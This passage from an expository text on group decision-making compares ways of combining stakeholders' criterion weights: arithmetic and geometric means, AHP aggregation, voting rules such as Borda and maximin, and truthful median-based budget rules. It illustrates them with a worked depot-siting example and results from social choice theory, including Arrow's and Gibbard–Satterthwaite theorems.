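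The yardstick affects the arithmetic mean because it sets each person's share of the total weight, just as making their weights sum to 1 does. Giving cost a weight of 1 for both stakeholders assumes that the full swing in cost is worth the same to each. The first stakeholder's weights then add up to 5 and the second's to 1.25, so the first has an 80% share and the group's weight on everything except cost is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The geometric mean doesn't require a yardstick, because multiplying all of one person's weights by any positive number leaves the group's normalised weights unchanged.

 

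### A site that nobody prefers

Avoiding that choice has a price. Take two people, three criteria and two sites, X and Y:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1's weights | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Person 2's weights | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.100 |
| Geometric mean | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.150 |
| Site X's scores | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Site Y's scores | 50 | 50 | 80 |

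Both people prefer X, by 55 points to 53. X also ranks first under the arithmetic mean, but Y ranks first under the geometric weights, by 54.5 to 52.5.

The cause is the third criterion, which both people weight at 0.1 but which gets 0.15 under the geometric mean. The geometric mean of unequal numbers is lower than their arithmetic mean, so criteria 1 and 2 lose weight because the two people disagree about them. Dividing the weights by their sum then shifts some of the lost weight to the third criterion, where Y is far ahead.

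The previous section showed that any group weights other than an average of the members' weights will contradict a shared preference for some pair of sites. With only two criteria, the geometric mean lies between the members' weights, so it is an average under some set of shares and the problem can't arise. The problem is common with three or more criteria, and it occurs for the depot, where the geometric weights are not an average of the three stakeholders' weights under any shares. If one site scored 45 points more than another on cost, 5 more on environment and 75 fewer on safety, all three stakeholders would prefer it, by 5 points, 1 point and 1 point, but the geometric weights would put it half a point behind.

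Mohammadi and colleagues list the Pareto condition among the merits of their method, but they check it for criteria rather than alternatives. If everyone gives reliability more weight than empathy, so does the group. Stakeholders choosing a site care whether the group ranking respects a unanimous preference between sites, which this does not guarantee. Forman and Peniwati prove a result about alternatives, but it applies to the geometric mean of individuals' final totals, not to that of their weights. If everyone's total for X is at least as high as their total for Y, the geometric mean for X is at least as high as the one for Y.

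Averaging totals geometrically requires a scale with a true zero, as Forman and Peniwati stress, but the totals in the depot example have an arbitrary zero. If one site has totals of 10 and 90 from two people and another has 40 and 40, their geometric means are 30 and 40. Moving the zero so that every total rises by 100 changes the means to 145 and 140, which reverses the order.

A weight of zero affects the geometric mean even more strongly, because any product that includes zero is zero. Suppose stakeholder 1 moves the last 0.1 from environment to cost, giving weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The arithmetic mean still gives environment a third of the weight, and B still wins. The geometric mean removes environment altogether, although stakeholder 3 gave it 0.8, and A wins by 68.3 points to B's 56.1. Replacing the zero with 0.001 raises environment's geometric weight only to 0.09, and A still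 wins, so one stakeholder could suppress a criterion almost alone.

### Averaging judgements in the AHP

A group that uses the AHP can average at either of two stages. It can take the geometric mean of everyone's answers to each question, then calculate one set of weights and scores from those means. Or each member can do the whole calculation alone, and the group can average the members' final totals, which AHP users call priorities.

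In 1994 Ramanathan and Ganesh showed that averaging the answers can violate the Pareto condition, and they recommended taking the arithmetic mean of the priorities instead. Forman and Peniwati illustrate the violation with three people, two alternatives (A and B) and three equally important criteria. On the first criterion, persons 1 and 2 judge B twice as good as A, but person 3 judges A 99 times as good as B. The geometric mean of these judgments makes A 2.91 times as good as B. The second criterion is similar, but person 2 is the extreme dissenter. On the third, all three judge B nine times as good as A.

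If the ratios on the second criterion match those on the first, the second alternative wins by 0.74 to 0.26 for person 1 and by 0.53 to 0.47 for each of the others, but averaging their answers puts the first alternative ahead by 0.53 to 0.47. Person 3's ratio of 99 to 1 becomes a score of 0.99 in that person's own calculation, not much more than the 0.90 that a ratio of 9 to 1 would give, but it counts as 99 in the average of the answers.

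Van Den Honert and Lootsma, in *Group preference aggregation in the multiplicative AHP*, attribute the Pareto violation to the way analysts represent the group's decision. They question whether the Pareto condition is legitimate in this setting, and propose a geometric procedure that satisfies all the social choice axioms. The violation depends on the original AHP multiplying to combine people's answers but adding to combine criteria. If each person in Forman and Peniwati's example also multiplied across the criteria, persons 2 and 3 would prefer the first alternative, so the group would have no unanimous preference to violate.

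Forman and Peniwati defend averaging at either stage, depending on the group. They think that when members set aside their own preferences for the good of an organisation, the group becomes a new "individual" and the Pareto condition is irrelevant, so the group should average the answers. They think a group whose members keep their own values should average the priorities. Averaging the answers is reasonable for colleagues pooling rough estimates of the same ratio, where one person's error may cancel another's. It is harder to accept for the council's stakeholders, who have separate interests and would want to know why they had ended up with a site that all of them liked less.

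Even without several criteria, the ranking can depend on whether a group averages its members' comparisons or their weights. Saaty used the eigenvector method to turn a table of comparisons into weights. It makes each item's weight proportional to the sum of the other items' weights, each multiplied by how many times better the item is than that other item. *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method* (Bozóki and Csató, 2026) describes two people who compare five alternatives, using only the ratios 1, 2 and a half. For each of them, the method ranks alternative 1 first, with 23.06% of the weight against 22.43% for alternative 2. When their answers are combined by geometric mean, the same method ranks alternative 2 first, with 23.12% against 22.69%.

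The analyst can prevent this by calculating the weights from the geometric mean of each row of the table, because the two stages then always favour the same alternative. In Bozóki and Csató's example, this method ties alternatives 1 and 2 for both people and for the group. The margins in that example are less than one percentage point, and nobody has measured how often the eigenvector method goes wrong in this way.

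Users of the AHP also have to decide how much each member counts. Saaty suggested judging members on their expertise, experience and even persuasive ability, but someone then has to decide who does the judging. Ramanathan and Ganesh had the members judge one another and looked for shares of influence that stay the same when they are used to average those judgements. If one of two members gives themselves 60% of the influence and the other claims 70%, the shares come out at 43% and 57%, which favours the member who claimed more. Forman and Peniwati object that the method assumes people deserve the same influence over the choice of shares as over the decision itself.

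### When people disagree about the scores

So far, all the stakeholders at the depot have accepted the same scores. If they disagree about scores too, multiplying their averaged weights by their averaged scores can lead an analyst to reject an alternative that everybody prefers, even when both averages are arithmetic means.

Suppose person 1 has weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on two criteria, and person 2 has 0.1 and 0.9. Person 1 scores site X at 60 and 0, and person 2 scores it at 0 and 60. Both score site Y at 50 on each criterion. Each person prefers X by 54 points to 50. But the mean weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and X's mean scores are 30 and 30, so with averaged weights and scores X gets 30 points and Y gets 50.

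Each person gives X its high score on the criterion they care about, and averaging separately loses that connection. Statisticians measure such connections with a covariance, which is positive when people with higher weights on a criterion also tend to give higher scores. Write w̄ⱼ for the mean weight on criterion *j* and s̄ⱼ(a) for the mean score of alternative *a*. Then

mean of the totals for a = Σⱼ w̄ⱼ × s̄ⱼ(a) + Σⱼ covⱼ(a)

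covⱼ(a) = (1/K) Σₖ (w_kj − w̄ⱼ) × (s_kj(a) − s̄ⱼ(a))

For X, the covariance on each criterion is 0.4 × 30 = 12, and adding both covariances to 30 gives the correct 54. The covariances are zero if everyone agrees on the scores, which is why averaging the weights was safe in the earlier examples. They are also zero if everyone agrees on the weights.

In practice the covariance may well be negative, because people who care most about a harm may also judge it more severely. Suppose stakeholder 3 scores site B at 30 for environment, while the other two still score it at 60. The mean score is 50, and averaging weights and scores separately still puts B first with 54.0 points, ahead of A with 51.0 and C with 50.3. But stakeholder 3's total for B falls from 59 to 35, so the mean of the three totals is 49.7, which puts B last.

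Baucells and Sarin show how to keep a single set of group weights and scores without this error. The group weights are the same share-weighted averages as with common scores. The group score on each criterion is also an average, but each person's score counts in proportion to their share multiplied by their weight on that criterion:

group score of a on j = [k₁ × w₁ⱼ × s₁ⱼ(a) + … + k_K × w_Kⱼ × s_Kⱼ(a)] / [k₁ × w₁ⱼ + … + k_K × w_Kⱼ]

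With equal shares, B's group score for environment is (0.1 × 60 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 30) / 1.1 = 38.2, instead of 50. Using this score with the mean weights gives B the correct total of 49.7.

To derive the formula, they treat each person's view on each criterion as if it belonged to a separate member of a larger group, and apply their Extended Pareto Rule to every subgroup. Each person's weights already set the exchange rates among that person's criteria, so two people still need only one compromise to link them, whether on a weight, a score or the amount they would pay for an improvement.

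In their example, two people value money, environment and safety. The first gives money a weight of 0.4 and the second 0.5. On scales from 0 to 100, the first scores an outcome of 40 for money at 0.52 and the second at 0.46. They agree on 0.51, which gives the first person an 81% share in the scoring of money. Because the second person puts more weight on money, the first person's overall share is higher, at 84%, with shares of 86% for environment and 87% for safety. Alone, the first would pay 80.5 to move environment from its worst level to its best, and the second would pay 53.8. The shares imply that together they must pay 74.4.

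A group score depends on the weights, so B's environmental score would change if stakeholder 3 cared less about the environment, even if nobody changed their mind about B. That makes sense if the stakeholders disagree about how bad it is to lose a hectare of wetland, because each score then expresses a preference. But if they disagree about how many hectares the depot would destroy, caring more about the environment doesn't make anyone's estimate more accurate, and a survey of the site would settle the question better.

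Groups that combine probabilities and utilities face a similar problem, because expected utility is a sum of products, like the weighted total. In the previous section, two people favoured the same site, one because they expected a flood and the other because they did not. If their probabilities and utilities match the weights and scores in the two-person example, both prefer X, but a group that averages the probabilities and utilities separately chooses Y.

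Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that the problem extends beyond averaging. They assumed that a group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities and its utilities only on their utilities, that the group adopts any probabilities its members all share, and that its choices always satisfy a Pareto condition. Under these assumptions, every procedure for combining probabilities is dictatorial, meaning that the group adopts one member's probabilities.

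Under a weaker Pareto condition, the geometric mean has a role in combining beliefs. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, requires a group to maximise expected utility and to revise its probabilities correctly on new evidence. If the group also satisfies continuity and a minimal Pareto condition, it must combine its members' values arithmetically and their beliefs geometrically. New evidence multiplies each person's probabilities by the same factors, so a geometric mean gives the same result whether the group combines its beliefs before or after the evidence arrives. Weights express what people value, so this argument gives no reason to average them geometrically.

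### The claim that only one rule is valid

In *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making*, Wolfert (2026) rejects both the usual weighted sum and its geometric counterpart, which multiplies scores across criteria. Building on Jonathan Barzilai's theory of measurement, Wolfert argues that preference scores have no true zero, so only differences between them are meaningful. Wolfert therefore converts the scores on each criterion to z-scores, by subtracting the alternatives' mean score and dividing by their standard deviation, and holds that the weighted sum of these z-scores is the only admissible way to combine criteria.

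Wolfert illustrates the fault in the usual weighted sum with two job offers. Job A rates 15 for growth and pays €50,000, while job B rates 20 and pays €45,000. The weights are 0.6 for growth and 0.4 for salary. The sum favours A if salaries are in euros and B if they are in thousands of euros. The sports-car buyer in the first section makes the same mistake, which swing weights on a fixed scale already avoid.

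The argument for adding up differences is sound, but z-scores are not the only way to do it. Subtracting the mean from every score on a criterion lowers all the alternatives' totals by the same amount, so it can't affect their order. Dividing by the standard deviation can change the order, because it amounts to changing the weights. Setting the worst alternative to 0 and the best to 100 on each criterion would also remove the effect of units. Wolfert tests a rule of this kind and finds that it sometimes gives ties or a different order from the z-scores, but that doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

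The z-scores also depend on which alternatives are being compared. When there are only two, every z-score is 1 or −1, so the size of the differences has no effect. In one of Wolfert's examples, the first alternative scores 0.9 for quality and 0.2 for safety, and the second scores 0.7 and 0.6. With equal weights, the two tie on z-scores, although the second's lead on safety is twice the first's lead on quality.

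At the depot, z-scores with the mean weights rank B first, with 0.31 against 0.12 for A and −0.44 for C. If the council drops C, the two remaining sites tie on safety, so the standard deviation is zero and the z-score is undefined. Without safety, A ranks first with 0.03 against −0.03 for B, because cost has slightly more weight than environment. B's 40-point advantage on environment now counts no more per unit of weight than A's 20-point advantage on cost. The stakeholders gave their weights for full swings on fixed scales, and dividing by the standard deviation discards those scales. Wolfert takes the weights as given when arguing for z-scores, and so does not address how to combine the weights of several people.

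## What voting theory says about averaging

Averaging weights and voting are two ways to turn several people's preferences into one decision. Social choice theory studies both. Its most famous result applies when a group knows only how its members rank the alternatives.

### Arrow's theorem

Suppose each stakeholder gives the council a ranking of the sites and nothing else. The council wants a rule that turns any set of rankings into a group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists the five conditions that Kenneth Arrow placed on such a rule:

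1. It works for every possible set of rankings.
2. It always produces a complete and consistent ranking, so a group that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. If everyone prefers one alternative to another, so does the group. This is the Pareto condition.
4. The group's order of two alternatives depends only on how people rank those two. This condition is called independence.
5. Nobody is a dictator.

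Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are at least two people and three alternatives. Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny give a short proof in *Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria Decision Aiding*, based on which blocs can get their way. Suppose a bloc gets its way on A over B even when everyone else disagrees. Now let everyone in the bloc rank the sites A, B, C, and everyone else put B first. The group prefers A to B because the bloc gets its way, and B to C because everybody does, so it must prefer A to C. The outsiders could rank A and C either way, and by independence B's position can't matter, so the bloc gets its way on A over C whatever the outsiders think. Similar steps extend its power to every pair.

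Everyone together forms such a bloc, by the Pareto condition. Suppose the smallest such bloc has several members. One member ranks the sites A, B, C, the rest of the bloc rank them C, A, B, and everyone else ranks them B, C, A. The whole bloc prefers A to B, so the group does too. The group can't prefer C to B, because only the rest of the bloc does, and they would then be a smaller bloc with the same power. So the group ranks B at least level with C, and therefore ranks A above C. But only the one member prefers A to C, so that member alone would be a smaller bloc with the same power, which is a contradiction. The smallest bloc therefore has one member, who is a dictator.

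Arrow's independence condition prevents the council from considering how strongly people feel. Stakeholder 2 prefers A to B by 2 points and stakeholder 3 prefers B to A by 30, but their rankings show only the order. Averaging the weights avoids Arrow's theorem because it uses the stakeholders' total scores.

Amartya Sen proved that the impossibility remains even when each person's strength of preference is known, if those strengths cannot be compared between people. Without such comparisons, dividing all of stakeholder 3's totals by ten would change nothing that matters, yet the sum of the three totals would then favour A by 126.9 to 119.9. Once the group can compare gains between people, adding up the totals meets all of Arrow's conditions. Averaging therefore escapes the theorem only because the stakeholders' shares already include such a comparison.

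A group can also avoid the problem if some rankings never occur. With the depot's scores, nobody who uses the additive model can rank B last, because preferring A to B requires a weight on cost more than twice the weight on environment, while preferring C to B requires more weight on environment than on cost. The sites can therefore be placed in a line, A, B, C, so that each person's preference falls as they move away from their favourite in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting gives a consistent ranking when an odd number of voters all have them.

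### Whether the AHP escapes the theorem

People who use the AHP give ratios, not just rankings. Peniwati (1996), in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process*, argues that the method "negates Arrow's impossibility".

The proof deals with one criterion at a time. Each member judges how many times better one alternative is than another, and the group prefers the first if the geometric mean of these ratios is above 1. If every member's ratio is above 1, so is the mean, so the Pareto condition holds. Independence holds because the mean for a pair uses only the ratios for that pair. No single member controls the mean. If each member's answers are consistent, so that A is six times as good as C whenever A is twice as good as B and B is three times as good as C, then the means are consistent too and produce a ranking.

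These steps are sound, but they don't contradict Arrow's theorem, which is about rankings. Peniwati concludes that the theorem fails when preferences are cardinal, meaning that they show strength as well as order. Sen's result shows that cardinal preferences alone aren't enough to avoid it, and the geometric mean relies on comparing strength of preference between people. Suppose one person judges A three times as good as B, and another judges B twice as good as A. The geometric mean of their A-to-B ratios is 1.22, so the group prefers A. If the second person uses bigger numbers and says "four times" for the same strength of feeling, the mean falls to 0.87 and the group prefers B.

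The proof also does not cover combining the criteria, the step that produces the Pareto violation in Forman and Peniwati's example. When a person's answers are inconsistent, Peniwati uses the priorities calculated from all of that person's comparisons. Answers about a third alternative can change those priorities, so independence holds only in a weaker sense. This limitation is related to rank reversal.

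### Six rules and three sites

The council could apply several rules to the same three stakeholders. Under majority voting, the group prefers one site to another if more people do. In the Borda count, each person gives 3 points to their favourite site, 2 to the next and 1 to the last, and the site with the most points wins. The median rule takes the middle of the three weights on each criterion, which gives stakeholder 2's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Maximin judges each site by the lowest of its three totals. The product rule multiplies those totals, and the table gives the cube root of the result.

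| Rule | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weights | 51.0 | 57.7 | 50.3 | B, A, C |
| Majority voting (contests won) | 2 | 1 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Borda count | 7 | 6 | 5 | A, B, C |
| Median weights | 59 | 57 | 40 | A, B, C |
| Maximin | 29 | 57 | 33 | B, C, A |
| Product of totals | 48.1 | 57.7 | 46.9 | B, A, C |

Majority voting favours the site with more supporters, however mild their support. Its best defence is Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that, for two alternatives, it is the only rule that works for all possible votes, treats voters alike, treats alternatives alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. Majority voting also needs no weights and no judgement of whose gain is larger. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey which implies that, if the council cares about total satisfaction, each person's votes should be proportional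 to what they have at stake. Giving the stakeholders 8, 2 and 30 votes makes B beat A by 30 to 10, the same comparison that the mean weights make. So the choice between majority voting and averaging depends on whether the council trusts those numbers.

Bouyssou and colleagues show that a majority vote can elect a candidate whom almost half the voters think the worst. In their example, there are 26 candidates. 51 voters rank *a* first and *z* last, 49 rank *z* first and *a* last, and everyone ranks *b* second. Candidate *a* wins. Majority preferences can also form a cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century. If three people rank three sites A, B, C, then B, C, A, and then C, A, B, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. If all rankings are equally likely, which Bouyssou and colleagues call a questionable assumption, about half of elections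 with 25 voters and 11 candidates have no candidate who beats every other.

The Borda count gives some credit to a compromise that many people rank second. Peyton Young proved in 1974 that it is the only way of choosing winners that meets four conditions. It treats the alternatives alike, gives a lone voter their favourite, and declares a tie when voters split evenly on every pair. And if two groups voting separately have winners in common, those are the winners when the groups vote together. However, it measures how strongly a voter prefers one site to another by the number of sites ranked between them, so irrelevant sites can affect the result. Suppose somebody proposes two more sites, one scoring 10 on cost, 30 on safety and 50 on environment, and the other scoring 10, 20 and 45. Both are worse than C on every criterion. Stakeholders 1 and 2 rank them last, but stakeholder 3 ranks them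 between B and A. With 5 points for first place, B now beats A by 12 to 11.

The median rule limits the effect of extreme weights, which is useful when they may be mistakes or bluffs. But it does not reflect how strongly a minority cares. Stakeholder 3 could raise the weight on environment from 0.8 to 1 without changing any of the medians. The medians also may not add up to 1. If three stakeholders each put all their weight on a different criterion, every median is zero.

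Maximin protects whoever would do worst. It is based on a principle from the philosopher John Rawls, who applied it to basic goods such as income rather than satisfaction. The case for it is strongest when a decision could seriously harm someone, as it may harm the resident beside the wetland. But it allows a tiny loss to the worst-off person to outweigh any gain to others. A site with totals of 56, 95 and 95 would lose to B, whose totals are 57, 57 and 59. Maximin also requires the council to compare stakeholders' levels of satisfaction, for example to judge that stakeholder 3 at 29 is worse off than stakeholder 1 at 33, whereas averaging requires comparing only their gains.

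The product rule favours balanced totals, but less strictly than maximin. Multiplying all of one person's totals by ten leaves the order of the sites unchanged, so the council doesn't need a common unit of satisfaction. It needs a meaningful zero for each person, which the depot's totals lack. Anyone whose total for a site is zero can also veto that site.

Deschamps and Gevers (1978) assumed that a group can compare both levels and gains between people, and added a few conditions to Arrow's. The rule must treat people alike, ignore anyone who is indifferent between all the alternatives, and not always side with the person who will be best off anyway. They proved that the group must then either add up the totals, except perhaps when there is a tie, or use maximin with ties decided by the next-worst-off person. Both rules choose B, so the case for A depends on doubting the comparisons between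 stakeholders.

### Counting people or groups

The council also has to decide who counts as one stakeholder. Suppose stakeholders 1 and 2 are both business associations, and the council averages their weights first and then averages the result with stakeholder 3's. Each association then has a quarter of the influence, and stakeholder 3 has half. B wins with 58.0 points, but C is now second with 57.3 and A last with 45.5. The voting results change even more. If the associations share one vote and stakeholder 3 has the other, every majority contest is a tie, and the Borda count gives each site 4 points.

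The other side can gain by splitting into several organisations. If three environmental organisations with stakeholder 3's weights each get an equal share, their joint share is 60%, which is enough for C to win. C also wins a majority vote by three to two. So whoever decides which stakeholders to invite can determine the chosen site without changing any stakeholder's weights.

An analyst can average within groups and then across them without changing the result by weighting each group's mean by its number of members. Under some voting rules, however, a candidate can win in every group and still lose the combined vote. Bouyssou and colleagues describe a two-round election in which *a* would win among 13 town voters and among 13 country voters if the two groups voted separately. When all 26 vote together, *a* comes third in the first round and is eliminated.

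Counting stakeholders equally makes sense when they are individuals with similar standing. It makes less sense for organisations, since an association with 5,000 members and one with 50 each submit one set of weights. A council could set each organisation's share of the average in proportion to its membership, or give each type of interest an equal share, but it should decide before anyone has seen which site each choice favours.

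### Exaggerated weights

Stakeholders 1 and 2 prefer A, but B wins under the mean weights. Neither can change this alone. If stakeholder 1 claims to care only about cost, B still leads by 58.7 to 56.0, and if stakeholder 2 does so, B leads by 58.7 to 58.0. If both do it, A wins by 63.0 to 59.7. Stakeholder 3 can respond by putting all the weight on environment, but that only ties A and B at 60. If stakeholder 3 reports honestly, A wins, though it scores 30 points lower than B on that stakeholder's own weights.

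Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that voting has the same problem. If a rule always picks one winner, accepts any rankings and allows at least three alternatives to win, then either one voter is a dictator or somebody can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking. Voters may need detailed information about others' preferences to find such a ranking, and under some rules the calculation is very hard. Exaggerating a weight is much easier, because a stakeholder who wants a cheap site only has to claim to care more about cost.

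In *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how much people exaggerate their reports when each wants the average to land as close as possible to their own target. In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own report. If the targets all differ, everyone except at most one person exaggerates as far as the rules allow in equilibrium.

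For the environment weight alone, the stakeholders want 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. In equilibrium, stakeholders 1 and 2 report 0 and stakeholder 3 reports 1. The mean is 0.33, close to the 0.37 that honest reports would give. If stakeholder 2 wanted 0.4 instead, the others would still report 0 and 1, and stakeholder 2 could make the mean exactly 0.4 by reporting 0.2. Stakeholders can reach an equilibrium without knowing each other's targets if they see the latest reports and revise their own in turn. A workshop that displays everyone's weights and then invites changes gives them this opportunity.

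Li and colleagues also explain why organisations still use the mean. It lets people with extreme views influence the result, gives good estimates if everyone is honest, and is easy to explain.

The median is the standard remedy for manipulation. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that it resists manipulation when the group is choosing one number and each person prefers results closer to their ideal. Someone whose preferred weight is above the median can't change the result by reporting a higher one, and reporting one below the median moves the result away from what they want. The other rules with this property add fixed votes, called phantoms, before taking the median.

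With two criteria, stakeholders can't gain by misreporting their weights when the group uses the median, even if they care only about which site wins. A false report can only move the median further from a stakeholder's own weight, if it moves it at all. As the median moves further away, the site it selects gets no better for that stakeholder, and often gets worse.

With three or more criteria, the medians have to be adjusted to sum to 1, which could create new reasons to lie. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, solved this problem for budgets, whose shares also sum to 1. They assume that people prefer budgets with a smaller total difference from their own, added up over every item. Choosing the budget that minimises the sum of these differences across people gives no one a reason to lie, but it favours majorities. If 100 people want the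 whole budget spent on one project and 99 want it spent on another, the first project gets everything.

In such cases, their alternative splits the budget in proportion to the number of voters on each side, and it is also truthful. With three stakeholders, it adds four phantom votes to each criterion, spaced evenly from 0 to a number *x*, and takes the median of all seven. It raises *x* until the three medians sum to 1. For the depot, this happens at *x* = 0.7, and the weights are 0.467 for cost, 0.300 for safety and 0.233 for environment. A and B then tie at 57.0, and C scores 42.3. With only two criteria, the rule gives the same weights as the mean does when stakeholders exaggerate, but under this rule they can report honestly. A later paper, *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024), presents other kinds of truthful rules.

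*Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) notes that the protection fails if preferences are single-peaked but don't follow that measure of distance. Preferences for a particular site don't follow it either. Suppose site X scores 40 points more than site Y on cost, 79 fewer on safety and 20 more on environment. Stakeholder 3 prefers X by 12 points, but honest reports put Y ahead by 0.4. If stakeholder 3 claims weights of 0.6 for cost, 0 for safety and 0.4 for environment, the group's weights become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. X then wins by 0.3, even though the group's weights are now further from stakeholder 3's real ones.

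Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed that voters grade each alternative and that the group take the median grade. They proved that, under this rule, voters have no reason to lie if they want the group's grades to match their own. If voters instead care about which alternative wins, no grading rule that meets Balinski and Laraki's basic conditions can rule out lying.

People may not exaggerate even when they could gain by it. The 2022 paper cites experiments in which participants were often sincere under a median rule that sometimes rewards lying. A council shouldn't count on the same sincerity from stakeholders who could gain or lose millions of pounds.

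### Criteria as voters

Voting theory can also describe how criteria are combined, with each criterion as a voter and each alternative as a candidate. Kenneth Arrow and Hervé Raynaud published a book on this connection in 1986, and Bouyssou and colleagues examine how far it holds.

On cost, the depot sites rank A, B, C. On safety, A and B tie ahead of C. On environment, the order is C, B, A. If each criterion's ranking counts as a vote weighted by the criterion's mean weight, A beats B by 0.400 to 0.367, and both beat C by 0.633 to 0.367. The vote counts only which site is ahead on each criterion, so A wins even though it leads B by 20 points on cost and trails B by 40 on environment.

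Arrow's theorem also applies if the analyst knows only the order of the sites on each criterion. The additive model avoids it because swing weights make scores on different criteria comparable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a satisfactory rule for several people and several dimensions of welfare needs comparisons across both. Swing weights allow comparisons only between criteria.

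Bouyssou and colleagues reject some critics' conclusion that Arrow's theorem dooms multi-criteria analysis. Criteria can differ in importance, whereas elections treat voters alike. The list of alternatives often changes during an analysis, so independence matters more than in an election with a fixed list of candidates. A decision maker can also compare some alternatives directly. They may clearly prefer both X and Y to Z but be unsure which of X and Y they prefer. An analyst can then use the clear preferences to set the weights for the difficult comparison, which has no equivalent in an election.

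Grades offer a middle course between rankings and scores. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, considers scientists who choose between theories by grading each one on criteria such as accuracy and simplicity. The theory's overall grade is the median. When several scientists are involved, the result can depend on whether they combine criteria or people first. Here are the grades of one theory in his example:

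| | Scientist 1 | Scientist 2 | Scientist 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | Good | Good | Fair | Good |
| Criterion 2 | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Criterion 3 | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Median | Good | Good | Fair | |

The median of the bottom row is Good, and the median of the last column is Fair. The rival theory in the example gets Fair by the first method and Good by the second, so the order of the two steps decides which theory wins. Arithmetic means with common scores don't have this problem.

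Suzuki, Moretti and Aleandri (2025), in *Ranking alternatives from opinions on criteria*, combine both uses of voting theory. People rank the criteria, and each alternative either meets a criterion or doesn't. Their rule orders the criteria by Borda count. An alternative ranks higher the more criteria it meets, in that order, before it fails one.

Their example ranks seven voting rules by six properties that people might want a voting rule to have. Three people rank the properties, and the most popular is monotonicity, which means that extra support never hurts a candidate. Six of the seven rules have it. Four of these also have the second property, and two of the four, the Copeland and Kemeny rules, have the third and fourth. Neither has the fifth, so they tie for first. These two also come first when each rule is scored by the total Borda points of the properties it has.

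Suzuki and colleagues prove that their rule is the only one that satisfies five axioms. Under the most demanding axiom, a small rise in support for some criteria can change the order of two alternatives only if at least one of them meets all of those criteria. The rule therefore allows no compensation, so an alternative that fails the most popular criterion can't make up for it on the others. But the rule avoids swing weights, because a criterion that is either met or failed has only one possible swing. *Aggregating Rankings of Coalitions to Rank Individuals* (2026) extends related methods to several criteria at once, including qualitative ones that are hard to score.

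To apply the rule to the depot, the council would have to turn scores into passes and fails. Suppose the pass marks are 50 for cost, 40 for safety and 50 for environment. Cost is the most popular criterion, and sites A and B pass it. Only B also passes the other two, so B ranks first, A second and C last. If the council raises the pass mark for cost to 65, B fails at the first step and A ranks first.

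## What a weighted sum can and cannot choose

The additive model allows full compensation. Only the total counts, so a large enough gain on one criterion makes up for any loss on another. A pass-or-fail rule prevents this.

With the mean weights at the depot, one point on environment offsets 0.367 / 0.400 = 0.92 points on cost, whatever the site's scores on the two criteria. A site that falls from 90 to 80 on environment needs 9.2 more points on cost to keep its total, and so does a site that falls from 10 to 0. Site A scores 20 on environment. If a score of 0 means losing the whole wetland, a council using these weights would accept that loss at Site A in return for a saving of £3.7 million.

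The trade-off rate between criteria is constant in points, but it need not be constant in pounds or hectares. Tofallis (2014), in *Add or multiply?*, objects that a weighted sum treats someone who will work for $50 an hour as equally willing to work eight hours a day or twenty. That is a fair criticism of adding up raw measurements. A curved value function solves this problem by letting each further hour of work lose more points than the last. But it can't make the worth of a point on one criterion depend on the score for another.

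### When adding is justified

Adding scores therefore requires mutual preference independence, which the diner's choice of wine violates. If two sites perform equally on some criteria, changing that shared performance should not change which site a person prefers. This must hold for every group of criteria. An analyst can test it by asking a stakeholder to compare two sites that both cost £34 million, and then the same two sites if both cost £46 million.

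Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that some additive model reproduces a person's ranking if preferences are continuous, at least three criteria matter, and the preference between any two alternatives depends only on the criteria where they differ. With only two criteria, a further condition is needed. The value functions in the additive model may differ from scores that an analyst has already obtained by asking for midpoints. For scores that measure strength of preference, Dias and colleagues also require that how strongly someone prefers one alternative to another depend only on the criteria where the two differ.

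Dias and colleagues give an example in which a weighted sum fails, a plan to protect a habitat with the amounts of prey and of predators as separate criteria. More predators may be welcome where prey is plentiful and disastrous where it is scarce. The preference reverses with the amount of prey, so no weights can represent it. They suggest replacing the two criteria with one, the balance between predators and prey.

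Correlated criteria can still be independent in this sense. Bouyssou and colleagues point out that cars with fast acceleration from rest also tend to respond well in fifth gear. A driver can want each of these qualities whatever the level of the other.

### Alternatives that no weights choose

Even when the condition holds, some alternatives can't win. Suppose three new sites have these scores on two criteria: P has 100 and 0, Q has 0 and 100, and R has 45 and 45. If the first criterion has weight *w*, the second has 1 − *w*, and the totals are

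P: 100*w*  Q: 100(1 − *w*)  R: 45

Since *w* and 1 − *w* add up to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Either P or Q therefore has at least 50 points, and R never ranks first. An average of several people's weights is itself a set of weights, so it can't put R first either. The same is true of the geometric mean, the median and any weights that stakeholders negotiate.

For a group, this can rule out the obvious compromise:

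| | Weights | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 90 | 10 | 45 |
| Stakeholder 2 | 0.1, 0.9 | 10 | 90 | 45 |
| Mean weights | 0.5, 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 45 |

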